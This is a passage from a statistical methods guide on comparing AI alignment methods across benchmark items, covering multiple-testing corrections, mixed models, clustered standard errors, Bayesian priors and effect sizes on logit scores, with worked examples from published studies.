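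If an item's true pass rate rises from 50% to 70%, the test reaches p < 0.05 only 16% of the time, and the observed rise in those cases averages 42 points, about twice the true rise. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction usually makes this exaggeration worse because it sets a stricter threshold. It controls the expected share of false discoveries among the listed items, but does not ensure that the effect sizes reported for the true discoveries are accurate.

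The simplest fix is to draw a fresh batch of answers for the flagged items and estimate the changes from that batch alone. Another option is to split the existing answers in half, select items using one half and estimate the changes from the other, but this leaves less data for each step. A third is to use a mixed model, which pulls extreme item estimates towards the average.

Effects found in carefully selected items can still fail to replicate. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for benchmark items that favour one family of models over another, beyond what overall ability explains. It split its models into two halves by owner and selected 250 items that were among the most uneven in both halves. Only 158 of these items favoured the same family in both.

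### The average difference is a separate question

In the example with 5-point changes in both directions, 5,000 answers per item are enough to show clearly that all 50 items changed. But the estimated average difference between the methods is zero, with an interval of about 1.5 points either way for new items. A researcher would be wrong to report "significant differences on 50 of 50 items" as evidence that one method is better, even though each of the 50 test results is correct.

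Testing each item separately can also miss an improvement that shows up in the average, because it ignores that the items all changed in the same direction. Suppose each of 50 items rises from 50% to 60%, and the researcher draws 20 answers per item from each model. The standard error of the change on a single item is nearly 16 points, so the procedure will usually flag nothing. But the average rise of 10 points has a standard error of 2.2 points and is clearly significant.

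Real models show both patterns. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B trained with different preference-optimization methods, CPO and RDPO. Their totals differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761. On one task, recognising a humorous change to a name, they scored 109 and 113 out of 250. Yet the CPO model led by about 30 points on the items whose correct answer was option A, and the RDPO model led by about 35 points on those whose answer was C. Luo and colleagues picked this example from a large table to illustrate the point, so such gaps are probably not typical. On average across 81 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, *SkillEval* (2026) found that the tuned version had higher estimated mastery of 38 skills and lower estimated mastery of 36.

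In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 398 HarmBench items and found a mean score of 0.776 for closed models and 0.507 for open ones. When they tested each item separately, comparing only models with similar overall refusal ability, no item showed a significant difference between the two groups. This comparison removed the average difference by design, so the null result does not show which group is safer.

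### Pooling the answers

A researcher with 20 graded answers to each of 50 items has 1,000 answers per model. An overall comparison that treats these answers as independent understates the variance of each model's score if answers to the same item are positively correlated. With $K$ answers per item and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same item, the true variance is $D = 1 + (K-1)\rho$ times the variance calculated by assuming independence. This factor, called the design effect, is the divisor in the earlier formula for the effective number of answers. At the earlier value of $\rho = 1/3$, 20 answers per item give $D = 7.3$.

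When both models answer the same items, some of the shared difficulty cancels. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the pass rates across items, $\sigma^2$ the average variance of single answers around those rates, and $r$ the correlation between the two models' pass rates. If both models have the same $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the variance of the lead on $n$ items is $\frac{2}{n}\left[\tau^2(1-r) + \sigma^2/K\right]$. The pooled test assumes $\frac{2}{nK}(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Dividing the one by the other, with $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, gives

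$$D = 1 + \big[K(1-r)-1\big]\rho.$$

If the two models are equally good on average, the pooled test at the 5% level has a Type I error rate of $2\Phi(-1.96/\sqrt{D})$. For $\rho = 1/3$ the rates are:

| Answers per item | Separate items, or r = 0 | Same items, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 47% | 17% |
| 100 | 74% | 47% |

The right-hand column shows why pooling sometimes seems harmless. With few answers per item and two similar models, the precision gained by testing both models on the same items offsets the precision lost by repeating each item. This no longer holds with more answers, because the pooled standard error keeps shrinking toward zero while the uncertainty from the choice of items stays the same. If method B changed every item by the same amount, $r$ would be 1 and the pooled test would be too cautious at any $K$. If half the items rise and half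 fall, the pooled test can understate the uncertainty.

Pooling can be unsafe even when the correlation is low. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with their originals, found correlations below 0.08 between measurements of the same item and reports that grouping them changed its intervals only modestly. But with a correlation of 0.08 and 20 answers to each item in two separate sets, $D$ would be 2.5 and the Type I error rate 22%. The study avoided this problem by resampling whole items, each with all its measurements. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) similarly groups all the responses to each prompt in a regression on refusals.

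### What published studies have tested

It is hard to find a clear published example that compares two alignment methods using repeated answers and a corrected test for every item. Many studies correct for multiple tests, but they usually test something larger than a single item. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), for example, compares original and fine-tuned models in 36 conditions of 100 questions each. Three other studies come close enough to show how item-by-item testing can go wrong.

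In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked how language models explain people's successes and failures. For each prompt, they added the probabilities that a model gave to effort and ability and subtracted those it gave to luck and task difficulty. They grouped the results into cells, such as the successes of Korean women in sport, and ran a one-sample t-test on each cell to see whether its average differed from zero. Across all models and groups, 2,412 of the 2,940 tests in their table were significant before correction and 2,391 after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction removed only 21 because about four-fifths of the tests had small p-values, which put the corrected cutoff near 0.04.

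These tests compare each cell with zero, not with another identity. If a model credited everyone's success to effort equally, every success cell would be significant even though the model showed no bias. Raj and colleagues therefore have to establish bias from differences between groups, not from the number of tests that remain significant after correction. They say they place more weight on the size and consistency of the effects. The p-values may also be too small, because each sentence template appears with five names per identity. If the t-tests treat those five versions as independent, the design effect applies.

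In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items. They tested individual items for joint effects, where a pair of identities, such as gender and sexual orientation, has an effect beyond the sum of their separate ones. To compare statistical methods, they built data sets from real answers with all such joint effects removed. One method fitted a separate regression to each item and used Bonferroni's correction, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg, but it still reported at least one false effect in every item-level data set.

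The standard errors were at fault because they assumed that answers vary equally in every group. With standard errors that allow for unequal variation, only 3.3% of the data sets contained a false positive. A correction for multiple tests assumes that the p-values are right, and it makes errors in them matter more because it relies on extremely small p-values. With 738 pairs of identities and up to 82 items, there are about 60,000 tests, and each needs a p-value below one in a million to count as significant. At that level, a standard error that is 20% too small makes a false positive about a hundred times as likely. Tests on graded scores can have this weakness, but Fisher's test on independently sampled pass/fail answers does not.

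When Rahul and colleagues rounded the artificial answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, even the corrected version flagged something in 99.3% of the data sets. Rounding creates small joint effects in nearly every pair of identities, and a sensitive test on 10,000 personas will detect some of them. The researchers also repeated their audit of real models on a fresh sample of 5,000 personas, using their own method, which tests all items together. Only about half of the flagged pairs reappeared. The smaller sample explains some of the losses, but we would also expect losses if many of the original effects had only just crossed the threshold by luck.

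Mytsyk and colleagues trained models to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to change their answers when a user voices an opinion. They treated all 166 tests in their paper as one family and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%, which left 77 results significant. The largest p-value among these was 0.0228, below the threshold of 0.0232 at that rank. They note that the procedure bounds the expected share of rejections that are false but doesn't show which ones are.

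Each of the 166 tests compares one score before and after training, such as the share of 100 test questions on which the answer flips. None compares two training methods, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained each configuration only once. One of the 77 significant improvements came from a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer every time and so could hardly flip. Its score really did fall by 24 points, but this had nothing to do with honesty. Under another prompt, the same model's score got 24 points worse. The tests could not detect this because they were all one-sided and tested only for improvement.

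### Finding out which items changed

Item tests can show where two models behave differently, which an average cannot. For example, a new method might leave the overall refusal rate unchanged but make the model answer three requests about weapons that it used to refuse, which is important for a developer to know. Controlling the FDR is sensible here because a person will read through the flagged items and can tolerate a few false leads. Some correction is clearly needed, because in the automated searches for behaviour patterns that Madras and colleagues measured, 40% to 95% of the reported discoveries were false.

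Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) show how to make such a search more informative in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compare an original model with a modified one on groups of related prompts. In each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes, in words, a difference between the two models. A second language model then scores answers to other prompts from the same group without being told which model wrote them, and a rank test checks whether the proposed difference separates the two models' answers. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the groups.

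A validated difference is evidence about other prompts of the same kind, because the prompts used for testing played no part in suggesting the difference. Repeated answers to one prompt cannot provide that evidence. After one model was trained on another's reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 groups produced a validated difference. After a much narrower edit of a model's stored knowledge, the average was 41, with a standard deviation of 12, so the count alone is again an unstable measure.

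Pope and colleagues therefore also report how well each difference separates the two models. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than one from the other, which is 50% if the difference does not separate the models. For the model trained on reasoning, the validated differences in these groups averaged 74%, and the weakest was 59%. A list of changed items from an alignment benchmark would likewise be more useful if it gave each item's change in pass rate, estimated from fresh answers, with its interval.

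## Mixed models for several methods and grouped items

A researcher can use a single mixed model to estimate the average difference between two methods and to identify which items changed. A mixed model is a regression that describes all the scores at once, with a separate term for each factor that could raise or lower them. It also handles three or more methods, and items that come in groups, such as several questions about one text.

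### Building the model

Start with one answer from each method to each item. The score of method $m$ on item $i$, which belongs to group $c$, is

$$s_{icm} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{ic} + \varepsilon_{icm}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\alpha_m$ is how far method $m$ is above or below it. The term $u_c$ is how easy the group is, and $\delta_{ic}$ is how easy the item is relative to its group. The residual $\varepsilon_{icm}$ is everything left over, including random variation in the single answer.

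The method effects are fixed effects, meaning the analyst estimates each one directly. The group and item terms are random effects. The analyst assumes they come from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the spread of each distribution. Messing gives the usual reason for this distinction, which is that researchers choose language models deliberately and want conclusions about those particular models, but about all the items they might have drawn.

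For pass/fail scores, a linear model can predict pass rates above 100%. The logistic version avoids this by modelling the log-odds of a pass:

$$\log\frac{p_{icm}}{1-p_{icm}} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{ic}.$$

The difference between two method effects is then the logarithm of an odds ratio for the same item. In the 60-item example where A alone passes 14 items and B alone passes 5, this odds ratio is 14/5 = 2.8. The overall pass rates of 65% and 50% gave 1.86. Both figures are correct, but averaging over easy and hard items moves the overall ratio closer to 1. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports odds ratios from models of this kind for its pass/fail outcomes, which are not comparable with ratios computed from plain pass rates.

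The estimated variances also help in deciding whether to add questions or collect more answers per question. NIST fitted logistic mixed models to the answers of 22 language models and compared two tasks on which some of the language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, more of the variation was between questions. On a test of logical validity, the language models were less consistent when they answered the same question again. Extra answers per question would therefore help more on the logic test, and extra questions would help more on the word problems.

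### Partial pooling

A case study for the statistical software Stan distinguishes three ways to estimate pass rates from repeated trials. Complete pooling treats all items as having the same pass rate. No pooling treats them as unrelated, as fifty separate item tests do. Partial pooling estimates from the data how similar the items are, and moves each item's estimate further towards the average the more similar they are.

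Return to the benchmark of 50 items with 20 answers per item from each method. On one item, the pass count is 10 for A and 18 for B, a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 13. Suppose that B's average lead is 5 points and that the true leads on individual items vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The partially pooled estimate keeps a share of the item's distance from the average:

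$$5 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+13^2}\,(40-5) \approx 18 \text{ points},$$

with an interval from about 2 to 34. The estimate is lower because a raw difference of 40 points is more likely to come from a moderate change and good luck than from a change that large. One model thus yields the average lead, the spread of leads across items and an estimate for every item, without a count that depends on a significance threshold.

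*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for such models from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper states that these analyses need no adjustment for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything together. That is reasonable for effects that the model pools, since pooling makes extreme estimates rarer, but it does not hold for fixed effects. A researcher who compares six methods pair by pair has 15 chances of a false positive, whether the 15 differences come from one regression or from 15 t-tests.

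### Six language models on 1,497 questions

Mandujano Reyes made a comparison of this kind using real data from six language models, including Mistral 7B and two of its instruction-tuned versions. Each model had about 6 or 7 billion parameters. All six had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, and their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

In paired tests, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. Two corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive among the tests. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0033. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. It limits the error rate to the same level and always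 detects at least as many differences as Bonferroni's. Three pairs remained significant under either correction. Mistral's first instruction-tuned version scored 5.3 points below Mistral's base model and 4.0 points below the later tuned version, and Yi-6B, another base model, scored 3.8 points below Mistral's base model.

Family-wise control suits a ranking better than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does, because one false claim can decide which method people adopt. To see how much it matters, Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. Without correction, at least one of the six pairs was significant in 19.2% of the simulations. With Bonferroni's correction, the figure was 4.2%. (Six independent tests would have given 26.5% without correction, but tests that share a language model tend to err together.)

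The first mixed model that Mandujano Reyes fitted to the real data had a term for subject but none for question. Without a question term, differences in difficulty between questions in the same subject count as residual noise. This increases the standard error of a difference between two language models on $n$ questions, which is $\sqrt{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the residual variance.

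| Random effects | Residual variance | Standard error of a difference | Test that all six are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.1834 | 0.0157 | F = 3.07, p = 0.009 |
| Subject and question | 0.1265 | 0.0130 | F = 4.45, p = 0.0005 |

The incomplete model lost nearly all the benefit of pairing. Adding the question term brought the standard error close to 0.0128, the typical paired value. A standard error near the unpaired value therefore suggests that the model lacks an item term.

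*Beyond State-of-the-Art (2026)* appears to have the same gap. It asked several language models yes/no questions about 200 research papers, and fitted a logistic model with a fixed effect for each question and a random effect for each paper. Each item is one question about one paper, but the logistic model has no term for that combination. The paper reports no evidence of a difference between four language models and a baseline, but this result is weaker than it looks if the logistic model discarded much of the pairing. Going by its formula, the analysis also compares how often the language models answered yes, not how often they were right. Dunnett's test is a good choice of correction, though, because it compares each method only with a baseline, so six methods need 5 comparisons instead of 15.

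When Mandujano Reyes added the question term, only two of the three pairs remained significant in the mixed model after Bonferroni's correction. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033, which the paper presents as a sign of how fragile borderline rankings are. With Holm's correction, the cutoff for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so all three pairs remain significant in the mixed model too.

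The two analyses still differ in their standard errors. The mixed model gives every pair the same standard error of 0.0130 because it has a single residual variance. The paired standard errors ranged from 0.0113, for Yi-6B and its own chat version, to 0.0140, for two unrelated language models. This matters for alignment research because methods that start from the same base model tend to agree on more items. A shared standard error can therefore hide real differences between them and overstate the evidence that they differ from other models.

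The test in the last column of the table is an omnibus test. It divides the variation between the language models' averages by the residual variation to test the single hypothesis that all six are equally good. Mandujano Reyes recommends running it before any pairwise comparison. It gave 5.2% false positives in the simulation, but all four language models there were equally good. If a researcher compares five variants of DPO with an untuned model, the omnibus test will usually be significant because the untuned model is worse, which doesn't show whether the five variants differ from each other. Pairwise tests with Holm's correction control the family-wise error rate without the omnibus test.

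### Group effects that cancel

Questions about one text, or translations of one problem, do not count as independent observations. Clustered standard errors allow for this without a mixed model. For a single language model's average, Miller adds to the usual variance the products of deviations for every two items in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For the difference between two methods, the formula uses the item-by-item differences $d_{ic}$:

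$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Mandujano Reyes states that the mixed model with group and item terms recovers both formulas, provided that all items in a group are equally correlated. For a single average the argument is sound. Two scores in the same group share $u_c$, so their covariance is the variance of $u_c$, and adding this up over the group gives Miller's extra term. For a difference it fails, as subtracting B's score from A's on the same item shows:

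$$d_{ic} = (\alpha_A-\alpha_B) + (\varepsilon_{icA}-\varepsilon_{icB}).$$

The group effect cancels out of the difference between methods because an easy group is equally easy for both. In this model, two differences from the same group are uncorrelated, so the ordinary paired standard error applies however the items are grouped. Miller's formula for differences is for cases where they are correlated because one method's advantage is larger in some groups than in others. The paper's simulation of clustering could not reveal the problem because it covered only single averages.

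The 60-item example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the items cover six kinds of request, ten of each, and the 19 disagreements fall like this:

| Kind of request | A alone passes | B alone passes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +50 points |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | +30 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −20 |

Method A leads by 15 points on average. The mixed model with group and item terms gives this lead a standard error of 7.1 points, the same as it would if the disagreements were spread evenly over the groups. Miller's clustered formula gives 10.7 points.

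The mixed model needs a method-by-group term, $w_{cm}$, with its own variance $\sigma_w^2$. With $G$ groups of equal size, the variance of the difference becomes

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}\right).$$

Adding items to each group reduces only the second part. In the example, this model gives a standard error of 11.8 points, which is $\sqrt{6/5}$ times Miller's because it corrects for having only six groups. With so few groups, the 95% interval also needs a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, so it runs from −15 to +45 points, compared with 1 to 29 for the ordinary paired interval.

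The right interval depends on the claim. If the six kinds of request are the only ones of interest, new data would contain the same six, and the paired interval is adequate. If they represent harmful requests in general, the wide interval is appropriate. Likewise, a ranking on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects does not need the extra term, but a ranking on academic knowledge in general does. If the subjects were equal in size and each language model's accuracy varied across them with a standard deviation of 3 points, beyond the variation all six models share, the standard error would rise from 0.0130 to about 0.017. Only the largest of the three surviving differences would then remain significant after Bonferroni's correction.

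Interactions of this kind can be large. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in seven language models' scores across many languages into its sources. On reasoning tasks, 46.3% of the variation came from particular language models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, which was more than came from overall differences between the language models. These were whole benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to common sense, so the groups within one safety benchmark probably vary less.

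*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared six Gemini models on 428 items from nine subtests. Its logistic model has random effects for items and subtests, but the paper lists no model-by-subtest term. Without one, a logistic model can show that later versions score higher on these items, but not whether the gain is general or confined to a few subtests, even though the paper is about uneven progress.

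### Repeated answers

The same reasoning applies one level down, when each method answers every item several times. An item effect shared by both methods cancels in the difference. What remains is the variation in A's advantage from item to item, and ten answers to one item all share it. The model therefore needs a method-by-item term with variance $\sigma_v^2$. For $K$ answers per item, the variance of the difference is then

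$$\frac2n\left(\sigma_v^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K}\right).$$

If the analyst omits this term, the estimated standard error shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, even when there are few items. With one answer per item, the term is unnecessary because the residual already contains it.

Including an item term on its own is worse than including no item term. The table gives the Type I error rate of a nominal 5% test for the earlier case in which the two methods' pass rates correlate at 0.8 across items and the methods are equally good on average.

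| Answers per item | All answers pooled | Item term only | Item and method-by-item terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 17% | 25% | 5% |
| 100 | 47% | 54% | 5% |

The item term removes the item difficulty common to all methods from the noise, which makes the standard error smaller, but it doesn't account for how one method's advantage over another varies between items. A paired test on each method's average score per item accounts for this variation without a mixed model.

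*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* ran safety questions repeatedly under several conditions, such as with and without web search, and gave each prompt a random effect to account for the repetition. Its model has no condition-by-prompt term, so its intervals are probably too narrow for claims about other prompts. Messing's model includes item-by-language-model and item-by-prompt-wording terms.

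Omitting a reviewer-by-paper term may have changed a conclusion in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed individual points from AI and human reviews of published papers. When the researchers averaged the points for each paper and compared reviewers by paper, the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 differed in correctness with p = 0.046. A logistic mixed model of the individual points, with a random effect for each paper, gave p < 0.001. The researchers attribute the smaller p-value to greater statistical power. But several points by one reviewer about one paper are likely to be right or wrong together, and without a reviewer-by-paper term, the model probably overstates the evidence they provide. The paired result from the per-paper averages is therefore safer to quote.

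Refitting the analysis as an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors is an easy check on a mixed model. *AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages bias language models' judgements, did this twice, clustering once by item and once by language model. When clustered by item, the effects had the same signs and pattern of significance as in the mixed model. The second check is less dependable because there were only 12 language models.

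### Ratings and training runs

For ratings on a scale, a cumulative logit model estimates a threshold between each pair of neighbouring ratings, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. It assumes that a method multiplies the odds of exceeding every threshold by the same factor. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on models of this type, calls Miller's approach statistically correct but "very myopic", since regression models that cover nearly all these cases have existed for decades. That criticism has some force for ratings and for comparing many methods at once, but little for two methods with one score per item, because there the linear mixed model only reproduces Miller's paired formula.

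*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) uses a cumulative logit model with random effects for dilemmas. Six language models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, either alone or after discussion in groups of two or three. Discussion raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.31 (standard error 0.046), which multiplies the odds by 1.36. Each dilemma had a random slope for repetition number (each trial ran three times) but none for discussion. If discussion changes ratings more on some dilemmas than on others, the standard error is too small for a claim about dilemmas in general. The direction of the effect is more certain, because ratings rose for all six language models in dilemmas about harming someone directly, although for GPT-4.1 the rise was significant only in groups of three.

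Training runs can be random effects too. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small language models first on one language and then on English, and tested whether grammatical evidence in the first language carried over. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of conditions and fitted a logistic model with random effects for the 72 runs and for the test items. The logistic model estimates the variation between runs from all 72, on the assumption that it is the same in every combination, since three runs are too few to estimate it for each combination separately.

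One test had 50,400 items and the other had 130. For models trained on German first, with a fully shared vocabulary, the evidence changed the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.12 on the large test (95% interval 0.02 to 0.22) and by −0.16 on the small one (−0.56 to 0.25). If items were the only source of uncertainty, the interval on the small test would be about 20 times as wide as on the large one. It is only four times as wide because most of the uncertainty on the large test comes from the training runs, and extra items cannot reduce it.

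### Fitting the model to small data

Small benchmarks often contain too little information to estimate the variances. Suppose A's true lead varies across six groups of ten items with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the methods disagree on about 30% of items. Software estimates this variation by subtracting the spread expected from chance alone from the observed spread of the group leads. In this example, the result is negative about 40% of the time. The software then reports zero, and the analysis treats A's lead as the same in every group. Mandujano Reyes encountered the same problem in an early simulation with weakly clustered pass/fail data, where the software set both variances to zero and the model showed no clustering.

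The fitting algorithm for a logistic model may also fail to converge. *Bayesian Hierarchical Models 1*, a set of course notes from McGill University, shows this happening with a very simple model that has one random effect, for word prefixes. Changing the algorithm fixed the problem in that case. Some researchers simplify the model instead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations, kept an interaction between condition and judge whenever the model converged. This makes the choice of analysis depend partly on the data, much as a normality pretest does. The study reduces this problem by also fitting a range of alternative models.

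The course notes recommend Bayesian models, which put a prior on every unknown, including the variances. A prior spread over positive values prevents a variance estimate of exactly zero, and a prior on the method effect keeps the estimated effect finite when a method passes every item. Luettgau and colleagues state that their Bayesian hierarchical models remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

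The best support for this comes from the grouped-data simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, but those data came from the model's own priors. With real data, a stable estimate may owe its stability to the prior. In the 60-item example, the odds ratio of 2.8 changes as follows with different priors on its logarithm, all centred on no difference:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
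|---|---|---|
| no prior | 2.8 | 1.01 to 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.96 to 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.81 to 3.3 |

*Quality Without Usefulness* used a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 for its Bayesian models. This prior allows odds ratios up to about 19 in either direction and changes the estimate only a little. The narrower prior would suit a researcher who knows from earlier work that such methods rarely differ much. A report of a Bayesian result on 60 items should show at least two such rows. Priors on the variances matter even more when there are few groups, and no prior can supply missing information. Uppadhyay and colleagues left text-generation tasks out of their main analysis because 12 languages were too few to separate the effects of script and language family.

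Luettgau and colleagues also treat separate intervals that do not overlap as evidence of a difference, and full overlap as evidence of equivalence, a rule that researchers should not follow. In the 60-item example, the intervals for A and B overlap (53% to 77% and 37% to 63%), yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Two wide intervals may overlap fully only because there are few data. The interval for the difference is the one to examine, and a claim of equivalence needs a margin set in advance.

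Official guidance from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute favours these models, but for different purposes. NIST found that well-specified mixed models estimate accuracy on the wider population of questions more precisely than simple averages do, but they require extra assumptions, only some of which the analyst can check. Its evidence comes from 22 language models, which provide far more information about each question's difficulty than two alignment methods can. In the Institute's *HiBayES* summary, a Bayesian model and t-tests gave similar estimates of the difference between two language models. The Bayesian model was more useful on a benchmark of agent tasks, many of which the language models solved either always or never.

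Arawjo's documentation for *evalstats* describes the package's mixed models as experimental and recommends them only when some scores are missing. This is sound advice for the package's model, which has a method effect and an item effect. With complete data and one answer per item, such a model gives the same standard error for the difference between two methods as a paired analysis, so it is no more precise and can fail in more ways.

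With two methods and groups of equal size, a simple alternative to the mixed model is to compute A's lead in each group and run a t-test on the leads. In the example with six kinds of request, the t-test gives the same standard error (11.8 points) and interval as the mixed model with a method-by-group term, and it always converges. The full model is easier to justify when groups differ in size, scores are missing or there are several sources of variation at once.

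## Cohen's d on logit scores

A logistic model estimates log-odds from passes and fails. When a benchmark asks for a choice between two fixed answers, a researcher with access to the language model's probabilities can instead calculate the log-odds from them, without sampling any answers. Some researchers then summarise the difference between two language models as Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by a standard deviation. Together, these two steps can make a change in behaviour of less than one percentage point count as a very large effect by conventional labels.

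### From probabilities to logits

Before it produces each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a number $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. Engineers call these numbers logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For items with two possible answers, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second. Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum, so this difference equals $\log p_+ - \log p_-$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the first and second answers. If the model puts all its probability on these two answers, the difference is the log-odds of the first.

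*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses such a score to study moral judgements. The items ask whether an action is acceptable, either under a stated rule or given its consequences. The score is the log of the total probability of "Acceptable" and "Yes", with or without a capital, minus the log of the total for "Unacceptable" and "No". Shi steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and measured how far the score moved. The probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark items. Shi argues that changes in probability would be negligible on these items, while changes in logits remain meaningful.

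Logit scores can reveal changes that a small sample of answers would miss. Suppose a training method raises the probability of a harmful answer to one item from 0.1% to 1%. A researcher who draws 20 answers from each model will see no harmful answers from either about 80% of the time. Detecting the change on that one item with 80% power would take roughly 1,100 answers from each model, whereas computing the logits once per model would show it.

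The score ignores every other token, so it can be large even when the model would almost always begin its answer with something else, such as "It depends". It can also change when the model stays the same. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) traces differences in one model's logits to the number format, the software running the model and the batch of prompts processed together. A comparison of two methods therefore needs the same set-up for both.

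### How much behaviour a logit represents

Equal steps in logits are very unequal steps in probability:

| Probability of the answer | Change in logits | Change in percentage points | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.3 | 0.9 | unchanged |
| 24% to 76% | 2.3 | 52 | reversed |
| 40% to 60% | 0.8 | 20 | reversed |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.3 | 0.9 | unchanged |

For small changes, one logit is worth $p(1-p)$ in probability. That is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only 0.01 when $p$ is 1%.

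Suppose the logits of a harmful answer average −7 under method A and −5 under method B, each with a standard deviation of 1 across items. Cohen's d is 2, and the probability of the harmful answer on a typical item rises from 0.09% to 0.67%. If the averages were −1 and +1 with the same standard deviation, d would still be 2, but the probability on a typical item would rise from 27% to 73%.

The smaller change, from 0.09% to 0.67%, can still matter. Over a million such requests, it means about 6,700 harmful answers instead of 900. If the model has many users and the act does serious damage, this sevenfold rise could be the most important result in a paper. At temperature zero, however, neither model would give the harmful answer to the typical item. A d of 2 is compatible with all of these situations, so a reader needs the base rate to tell them apart.

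Averaging logits can reverse the direction of a result. For example, the probability of a harmful answer might fall from 45% to 40% on nine of ten items and rise from one in a million to one in a thousand on the tenth. The average probability then falls by 4.5 percentage points, but the average logit rises by 0.5 because the tenth item's logit rises by 6.9. A researcher who looked only at logits would conclude that the model had become more harmful, although it would give fewer harmful answers to these ten prompts.

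Shi's results show that a large shift in logit scores can change few answers. In one model, steering moved the average logit score by between 0.6 and 2.9 in four groups of 60 items, with absolute values of d between 0.40 and 1.66. Accuracy over all 240 items rose from 61.3% to 65.0%, a net gain of about 9 correct answers. On ten further items about consequences, the score moved by an average of 2.61 logits without changing any answers, while a comparable shift on ten items about rules corrected three.

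Shi treats this contrast as evidence that steering acts selectively on questions about rules, but also notes that the model may have been too confident about the other ten for the shift to reverse any answer. The second explanation doesn't require selectivity, since an answer changes only when the shift is larger than the score's distance from zero. Three changes out of ten versus none out of ten is also weak evidence of any difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21).

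Nobody has established how large a logit shift has to be before it matters. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges this and counts steering as effective if it moves the score by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. It justifies the threshold by noting that most interventions that move the score in that direction also reach 0.2. This shows that the threshold is easy to reach, but not that behaviour changes there. A shift of 0.2 raises a 50% probability to 55%, and a 1% probability to 1.2%.

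### Pooled d and paired d

Two different formulas go by the name of Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, distinguishes them with subscripts. For two separate groups, the divisor is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the scores within each group:

$$d_s = \frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}}.$$

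For paired data, the divisor is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences:

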